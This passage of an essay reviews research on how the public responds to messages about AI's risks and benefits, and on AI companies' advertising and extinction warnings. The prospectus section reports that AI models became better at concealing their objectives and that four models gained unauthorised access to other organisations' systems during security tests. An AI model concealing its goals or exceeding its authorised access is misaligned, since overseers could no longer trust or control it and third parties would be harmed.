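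Smaller studies of American media also find that other subjects get more coverage than existential risk. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* discussed societal and economic effects most often. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a study of established American media, lists existential risk as one of five recurring fears, alongside disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms and environmental harm.

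All of these counts stop before September 2026. That month, a columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the story. This is one columnist's impression, but the old figure of 7% would be a poor estimate for those weeks.

### The distraction objection

In June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called stories about existential risk fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific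 American* that year.

Critics say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from other harms and benefit AI companies. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence may replace one on police use of facial recognition. Lawmakers who think the danger lies in future systems may also write rules that spare the products already on sale. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accused OpenAI of wanting such rules.

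Extinction warnings can benefit AI companies by making their products sound very powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings can advertise the technology. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and describes extinction as a story that the industry itself has imposed. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

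The suspicion that extinction warnings are a sales pitch is weaker when applied to university researchers such as Russell, and encouraging senators to ban a product is a poor way to sell it. But a warning can both impress investors and alarm senators, and it can help a company even if the person giving it is sincere.

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He starts from a rule of risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk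 at about 1 in 100.

Price suggests holding AI to a safety standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at about one serious accident per 10 million flights. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction equals 800 expected deaths. In a well-known survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate for the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%, which equals 400 million expected deaths.

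He concludes that the heavier burden of proof falls on people who want to set the risk aside. They have to show that it is extremely unlikely, and he argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to do so. He also sees no reason to choose between near and distant risks, since good regulation has to deal with both.

One objection is that this rule would let anyone halt anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but says the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. His critics doubt those numbers. Michael Vermeer of the Rand Corporation, a research organisation, told the Los Angeles Times that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they rest on assumptions nobody can test. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told Vesti.bg that a scientific claim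 has to be one that evidence could disprove. Yet Vermeer and his colleagues also wrote that extinction "cannot be ruled out". The dispute is therefore about how much weight to give an expert's guess when there is no track record to check it against.

Even if Price is right, he has shown only that people should take extinction seriously. *Nature* also complained that doing so distracts from other harms, and whether it does is a question of fact.

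### A test with 10,800 people

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of the claim that extinction warnings distract from other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with hypotheses registered in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

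In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how big their impact would be.

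The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance alone could produce such a result, after correcting for the number of things tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
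| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Ratings for six of the seven immediate harms also rose, though only one rise was clearly larger than chance would produce. If the headlines had distracted people from those harms, the ratings should have fallen.

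The exception is the second experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is psychologically plausible, because a biased hiring program may seem minor compared with human extinction, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. A calculation from the published figures shows that the third experiment is still compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so any distraction effect is probably small.

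Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if taken literally, because extinction would be worse than an immediate harm such as job loss. Perhaps some participants rated the impact of extinction low because they did not believe it would happen.

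### Editors and lawmakers

Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought soon after reading five headlines. Critics such as *Nature*'s editors were at least as worried about newsrooms and parliaments, and a survey of this kind provides little evidence about those. Respondents can rate several dangers highly, but editors have limited space and committee chairs have limited time, so they have to leave something out. Warnings of extinction could also displace other concerns gradually over months of coverage, which a survey taken in one sitting cannot reproduce.

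To test whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, researchers would have to count stories, hearings and bills about those harms before and after a surge of extinction news, then estimate what the count would have been without the surge. The record after the 2023 warnings is mixed. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other forums were already dealing with present harms. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic dangers.

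Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, responded to the Zurich experiments by saying he had been wrong to think that warnings of extinction distracted from other harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought people working on safety and people working on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

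Extinction warnings are also unlikely to have displaced much coverage of other harms before late 2024, because the subject appeared in only about 3% of AI articles in the news counts. September 2026 is a better test, because extinction dominated the news for a while in a country where, as Axios noted, public opinion of AI was already worsening over jobs, power bills and data centres.

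## Experiments with messages about AI's risks and benefits

Campaigners for AI oversight must choose which dangers to talk about, and companies must choose which benefits to stress. Since late 2025, researchers have published several tests of such messages. In some, participants said which message they found most compelling. In others, researchers randomly assigned participants to different messages and compared their opinions afterwards. Only the randomized tests can show whether a message changes opinions, but the advice to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction rests mainly on a ranking of how compelling people found each message.

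### Ranking messages by appeal

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed the messages to 1,063 Americans recruited through online panels. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person did this 15 times, typically seeing each message three or four times.

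The technique is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. When people rate messages one by one, many give high marks to all of them. MaxDiff makes them choose. In an invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Inequality | 10 | 35 | −25 |
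| Extinction | 15 | 45 | −30 |

Each message's score in this example is its "most" picks minus its "least" picks. In a real survey, each person sees many different sets of four, and the researchers combine the answers into one scale for all 18 messages. The scores in the example add up to zero, so one message has to come last even if they all work. The lowest-scoring message can also have keen supporters. More people in the example chose extinction as the most compelling message than chose inequality.

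In the actual survey, jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. All three messages about children did about equally well, so the theme's score did not depend on a single strong message. Existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, it ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the lowest theme in every group.

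Messages about present dangers did not always do better than messages about catastrophic ones. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than those about inequality and mental health. Much of the mental health theme's low score came from a single message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, people picked the theme's messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Existential risk also had only three messages, and a different three might have scored better.

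### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons for the public's low interest in extinction, which would also explain why extinction ranks low. Their claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people dismiss reminders of death and cling to what they already believe. If this is right, people notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then dismiss it.

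The story of the chessboard illustrates their claim about exponential growth. A ruler agrees to pay one grain for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on, without realising that the last square alone requires more than nine quintillion grains. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, progress could accelerate in a similar way, and a scenario such as *AI 2027* will feel unrealistic to readers who expect steady change.

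As for personal experience, any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all this from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. Their results count against the point about death. Participants in their focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots, and messages about children did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, came third.

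Personal experience better explains why the children's messages succeeded, but it less easily explains why a film about nuclear war would mobilise the public. The researchers say *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, did so. They explain this by saying that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima at school, and that many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That may be right, but people have also seen plenty of films about rogue machines, and the researchers treat those films as a handicap because they make the danger look like fiction.

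Another, simpler explanation is that people have thought about extinction and consider other problems more important. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26% of people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other priorities mattered more, and many named climate change. This doesn't rule out terror management, since people may not notice their own avoidance, but a low ranking can be explained without it.

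MaxDiff cannot show that extinction messages fail to persuade anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that read nothing, and they did not measure opinions before and after. Suppose a jobs message would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and an extinction message would get 10. Both would be useful to a campaign, but if most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message could still score far lower. The survey also relied on people's predictions of what would persuade them, which may be wrong.

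Participants saw no opposing messages, either. Chong and Druckman also used people's ratings to identify strong frames, but they then tested those frames against opposing ones. In a real campaign, a message about lost jobs would face the obvious reply that AI will create new ones.

### The argument for concrete messages

The case for talking about jobs and children is political as well as psychological. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters pay little attention to an issue, as they do to AI, officials and lobbyists settle it, and the technology industry has the better lobbyists. A campaign therefore has to make people care about AI, and the quickest way is to link it to something they already care about.

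They argue that rules won in this way could also protect against catastrophe. Public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers on more dangerous systems. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda.

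The researchers admit that the weak point is the step from one harm to general rules. Lawmakers may respond to a scandal about teenagers only by setting age limits on chatbots. The step is even harder with jobs, because voters who fear unemployment have no particular reason to ask for safety tests, which don't prevent layoffs. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

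A successful message about AI and jobs can lead to economic proposals rather than oversight of AI developers. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pooled experiments on more than 1,000 online videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its sample script includes promises of a guaranteed new job, free health care and protected housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires, but no proposal to oversee AI developers.

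The same script includes a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a response from a technology-policy think tank, objected that this figure has no credible basis and called the firm's poll questions leading and its purpose partisan. The objection to the questions doesn't apply to the video experiments, which measured party support, but the objection to the 75% figure matters. A concrete message is not necessarily more accurate, and safety advocates who exaggerate job losses could be accused of fearmongering, as they already are over extinction.

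Campaigners may be able to raise both present concerns and catastrophic risks in the same message. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which a script that did so, starting with present concerns, became much more persuasive once it included a real incident.

### Messages about energy and the environment

For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), which Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council supported, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy and speeds the move away from fossil fuels. Two read that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. The fifth group, the control, read nothing.

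The texts changed beliefs about AI's environmental impact a lot, but changed support for regulation much less. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (it will help), the control group averaged 8.5. Positive texts raised the average by 20.5 points, and negative texts lowered it by 29.4. On a similar scale measuring support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, the control group averaged about 42. Negative texts raised that average by 5.4 points, and positive texts lowered it by 4.2.

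According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is weak. Their combined effect misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.069), and only the journalist's version significantly lowered support, by 6.0 points. The tests were also one-sided, so they counted only changes in the direction the researchers had predicted. This is legitimate because the researchers registered their predictions in advance, but it halves the P values. With a two-sided test, even the combined effect of the negative texts would narrowly miss the threshold.

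The positive texts were better at increasing demand for AI products. They raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points and shifted preferences towards AI thermostats by 11.2 points. The text was about energy savings in buildings, so it was close to an advertisement for these products. But it also made people more willing to pay for an unrelated product, a chatbot subscription. People seem to treat AI as one thing, so a company that praises one use of it may help to sell others.

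Brodeur and colleagues found that people who read negative texts about AI said they would use it less in future (a fall of 9.3 points), though the texts had no clear effect on their answers about household appliances. The paper's conclusion that positive messages attract buyers but negative ones do not deter them therefore holds for the appliances but not for AI in general. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference to any result.

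### Messages about jobs

In the largest of these experiments, which concerns work, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Grants from the Italian province of Bolzano supported the study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Participants were pessimistic before they read anything. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

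The other participants read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, and promised to promote the technology and protect workers. The table shows the difference from the control group, in percentage points.

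| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

The balanced statement gave people the good and the bad news together. Demand for intervention still rose by more than half as much as it did after the pessimistic statement, which suggests that the good news did not cancel out the bad. But the politician also promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Those are two interventions, and some readers may have responded to them rather than to the forecast.

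The statements mainly changed the opinions of people who had initially disagreed with them. The optimistic statement swayed pessimists, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. None of the statements changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. People became more supportive of government action because of what they thought would happen to the country, which counts against the idea that a message has to feel personal.

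The effects were no longer detectable when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December and January. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each comparison had a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a small lasting effect could have gone unnoticed. An American election and the collapse of the German government had also happened in the meantime. The original effects were probably larger than a real speech would produce, because participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

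### Explaining what AI is

Advocates can also try to change what people think AI is. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a guide to communicating about AI, bias and social justice from the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises advocacy groups on communication. It recommends giving concrete examples of harm, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because past arrests were concentrated there.

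The guide draws on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. Participants read either a short message, for at least 30 seconds, or no message, and then answered questions. A message comparing AI to an echo of society's biases made little difference on its own. When the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group.

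The FrameWorks Institute published these experiments in May 2026 but ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, when many participants had barely heard of ChatGPT. It tested each of 32 messages on several outcomes and counted any result with a p-value below 0.05 as significant, so a few of the effects it found are probably due to chance. It also asked participants about their support for specific laws and how much a candidate's position on AI mattered to them, but its published graphs cover only what participants understood about AI and bias.

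In the focus groups and interviews, some participants began by saying that AI thinks for itself and could take over. They calmed down when they read that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and has no awareness or consciousness. This is the most uncomfortable finding for safety advocates, but the institute counts it as a success because it considers fear of a takeover a misconception that distracts people from bias.

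But the reassurance doesn't address the safety advocates' argument, because an AI system could do great damage in pursuit of the wrong goal without being conscious. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction did not reduce concern about present harms. The focus groups suggest that talk of present harms might lead people to stop thinking about extinction, but they included only 36 people and had no control group.

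### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what a Harvard audience thought before and after an event at which Nate Soares argued that AI could cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about his book for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of the university's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counter-arguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

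The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

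The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the average overstates the effect. The study had no control group, some people may have felt they ought to agree with Soares, and he helped write up the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

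In an advocate's pilot study, which Wilson reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, 56% of people said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. This study has a similar weakness, because people who have just read an argument often feel they should report that it affected them.

### Risk messages against benefit messages

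The studies differ so much in design that their numbers cannot be added together.

| Study | Sample | Control group | Main outcome | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | No | Which message people find most compelling | Seismic Foundation, Centre for Future Generations, Blue State |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 Americans | Yes | Beliefs, regulation, subsidies, purchases | Canadian research council |
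| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in three countries | Yes | Demand for intervention, petitions | Province of Bolzano |
| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 Americans | Yes | Understanding of AI and bias | The institute itself |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | No | Estimated risk of catastrophe | The event's moderator and speaker |

Brodeur's and Battiston's teams each compared alarming and hopeful messages with no message, and both found that alarming messages raise support for government action. Hopeful messages seem to lower support, but the effect is smaller and the evidence is weaker. In the jobs experiment, the pessimistic statement raised support by 6.7 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Most people already wanted politicians to intervene, so support had more room to fall than to rise, yet the optimistic statement had the smaller effect. This is consistent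 with negativity bias, but it could also mean that the pessimistic statement was better written, since nobody checked that the two were equally strong.

Hopeful messages are better at raising support for subsidies and interest in products. A company that advertises AI's benefits can therefore expect to win customers without greatly reducing support for regulation.

The type of benefit probably matters as well. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. A passage on faster scientific progress by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew 38% agreement and 18% disagreement. Voters split almost evenly, 32% to 31%, on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment drew the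 most agreement, 60%, but it is hard to disagree with and contains neither a threat nor a promise. The Institute for Family Studies, which employs Toscano and Stone, has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. Like MaxDiff, the exercise measured what people already liked, not what changed their minds.

### Where the results conflict

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded from what people said that messages about jobs would get them to act. Battiston and colleagues gave people a message about jobs and then offered them a real petition on Change.org. The pessimistic message made participants want more government action but no more willing to sign. Some 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. They had to wait until the end of the survey for the link, which probably reduced signing. The two teams used different wording and surveyed people a year apart,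 but the Battiston experiment deserves more weight because it had a control group and a real petition.

The evidence on extinction also conflicts. Extinction came last in the ranking, but extinction headlines made people see AI as more capable of catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and newcomers at Harvard left more worried than they arrived. These results are compatible if most people would not choose to hear about extinction but are affected when they do. In that case, safety advocates' main problem is getting attention, and a ranking of short messages would make their argument look weaker than it is.

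An experiment to settle this would randomly assign people to messages about jobs, children or extinction, or to no message, then measure their support for a specific law and measure it again some months later. None of these researchers ran such an experiment. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial in June, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that would test part of this. It would include 1,500 participants, videos about AI replacing or assisting workers, and questions about AI regulation, but no video about extinction.

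## Companies that advertise AI and warn about it

AI companies publish both hopeful and frightening messages about AI, sometimes in the same month. They show customers commercials in which AI helps with a book club, while their chief executives write essays about losing control of it. The essays are mostly for lawmakers and researchers, but the public sees them too.

### Selling AI to people who dislike it

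By late 2026, advertising agencies had modest hopes for AI campaigns. Nika Rastakhiz, head of strategy at the agency Mother LA, was aiming for "a couple notches above apathy", according to Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?* Her agency tracks what people write about AI online, and she guessed that at least 90% of it has an "ick" quality. Much of the irritation comes from AI turning up where people don't want it or making stupid mistakes, so she looks for uses that are hard to object to, such as a tool that helps rescue stray dogs.

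Technology companies often promise relief from chores. Patricia McDonald of the agency Dentsu warned that this can backfire because some people enjoy the chore, and may not want an AI system to do their holiday shopping, for example. Howard Laubscher of VML, another agency, finds people more open to AI for logic and reasoning than for empathy and creativity. He considers the connotation of the word "AI" "completely negative", so he would leave it out and describe what the product does for the customer.

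These are the opinions of people who sell advertising advice, and they offered no test results. Many companies have also done the opposite. Serazio, a communication professor, studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, but he also describes commercials in which AI writes a child's fan letter or helps with a eulogy. He thinks companies choose such intimate moments because the word "artificial" suggests "fake", so they need to present AI as an authentic part of people's lives.

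A commercial that never mentions AI may sell its own product well, but it can't do much to improve AI's reputation, which would help the industry. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, praise for AI's energy savings also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot.

### Two Anthropic campaigns

Mother also made Anthropic's February 2026 Super Bowl commercials, which attacked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in its chatbot. The threat was a competitor's business model, and viewers could avoid it by choosing Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. By the standards of research on fear appeals, the message is well designed because the recommended action is easy and would obviously work.

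Anthropic's next big campaign was much darker. In July 2026 it ran a commercial during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes the commercial, which opens with a burning house. A voice asks whether AI can be trusted, over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd with software scanning the faces. Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the ad cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The slogan is "There's hope in hard questions", and Anthropic said in its announcement that addressing those questions was its job.

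OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire. The mockery shows that people noticed the commercial, but not that it made anyone more afraid of AI or more trusting of Anthropic. Unlike the Super Bowl campaign, the commercial raised a danger that viewers could only hope Anthropic would handle.

### What company leaders have said

Warnings from company leaders have become more specific since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and a government agency that could block them. The next month, employees of several AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for ways to deliberately slow AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway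 nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed the petition and Anthropic endorsed it.

In September Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, echoed the call (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). The leaders still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A few weeks later Altman argued that the world should accept some harm from AI for the sake of its benefits, and said he still disagreed with Anthropic on regulation (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, 2026).

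On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file in the United States before first selling shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

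The length of the risk section is weak evidence of how dangerous the technology is. A chart by Erin Davis of Axios, published with Mills's article, shows 69,800 words of risk warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But the warnings from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, ran to 50,400 words, and few people consider quantum computers a threat to humanity.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also proposed a law for the companies with the most advanced models. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine their models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors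 for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no values for those levels. Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

People explain such warnings in three main ways. Company leaders may believe what they say, they may be advertising how powerful their products are, or they may want rules that burden their rivals. One person can have all three motives, but each should show up differently in when the warnings began, what the companies ask for and what they give up.

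### Sincere concern

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI company leaders were worried about AI before they had anything to sell, and that experts with nothing to sell are worried too, as we would expect if the leaders are sincere (Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). In October 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei took part in a long discussion about how to deal with the dangers of superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried that many organisations would end up building powerful AI, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate on safety.

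Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

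Alexander helped to write *AI 2027* and belongs to the movement he is defending, but the dated documents are hard to dismiss. Someone arguing about superintelligence in 2013 could not have been trying to raise the share price of a company founded in 2021. The documents are evidence of what Amodei believed, but they don't explain why Anthropic bought television time to show gravestones.

### Warnings as marketing

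Altman himself has accused a competitor of using warnings about AI as marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too good at finding security flaws for a public release, and gave access to 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Altman compared this to telling people that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them and will sell them a shelter for $100 million (HotNews' *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*). Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* replied that Altman had done the same thing when he signed letters warning of extinction and asked Congress for regulation.

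Critics most often cite timing as evidence for the charge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of Anthropic, compares the dates of the company's 2026 warnings with those of its product launches and financing. For example, Amodei's September essay came ten days before a new model, and his November essay came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The blogger admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

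Coincidences of this kind are also easy to find when a company is busy. If a company has a launch or a financing event every 30 days, 20 of every 30 days are within ten days of one, so a warning published on a random day has a two in three chance of falling that close. To show that the timing was deliberate, a critic would have to find that more than two thirds of the company's warnings fell that close.

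The marketing explanation also depends on fear selling AI, and some reporting suggests that it may not. Marketing Brew reported that news about extinction had made the agencies' work harder. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the company would list public hostility to AI as a key risk to its business. The warnings may not attract investors either. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can grow.

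Fear could still attract some customers while it repels others. A parent who sees a cemetery in an advert during a football match may want less AI, while a bank's head of security may want Mythos before criminals get something similar. Altman's joke was about customers like the bank. The idea that warnings are marketing is therefore more plausible for Mythos than for warnings in general, although there was also a good security reason to keep a tool for finding software flaws away from the public.

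Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence than either side claims. The State of AI, a news site, points out that Anthropic had profited from warnings for years at little risk to itself, whereas it is legally liable for those in a prospectus. That is a reason to take the details seriously. But shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one it exaggerated, and by October one of Anthropic's own team leaders had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%. Even a completely cynical company would have included the warning. It might also have suggested, as Anthropic did elsewhere in the document, that it was the company best placed to deal with the danger (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

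Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that businesses may stress AI's dangers in public to present themselves as the ones able to manage them, and give Anthropic as an example. Their study of the European Commission's consultation cannot test this, because the relevant result comes from 38 business associations rather than AI laboratories, and the submissions date from 2020 and 2021, when Anthropic was just starting.

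The associations' public texts scored about one standard deviation higher than their survey answers on a combined measure of concern about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can understand an AI system's decisions). For 15 public authorities, the texts scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than the survey answers.

Part of the gap may arise because the two scores measure different things. A language model judged whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the participant was. An association that wrote three pages about accidents because the Commission had asked about them would get a high text score even if it wasn't very worried. A wide gap also doesn't prove that the survey answers were insincere. Among the participants with the widest gaps, those who reported high concern about safety still supported explainability more than the rest did, as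 one would expect if their answers were sincere.

### The regulatory-capture charge

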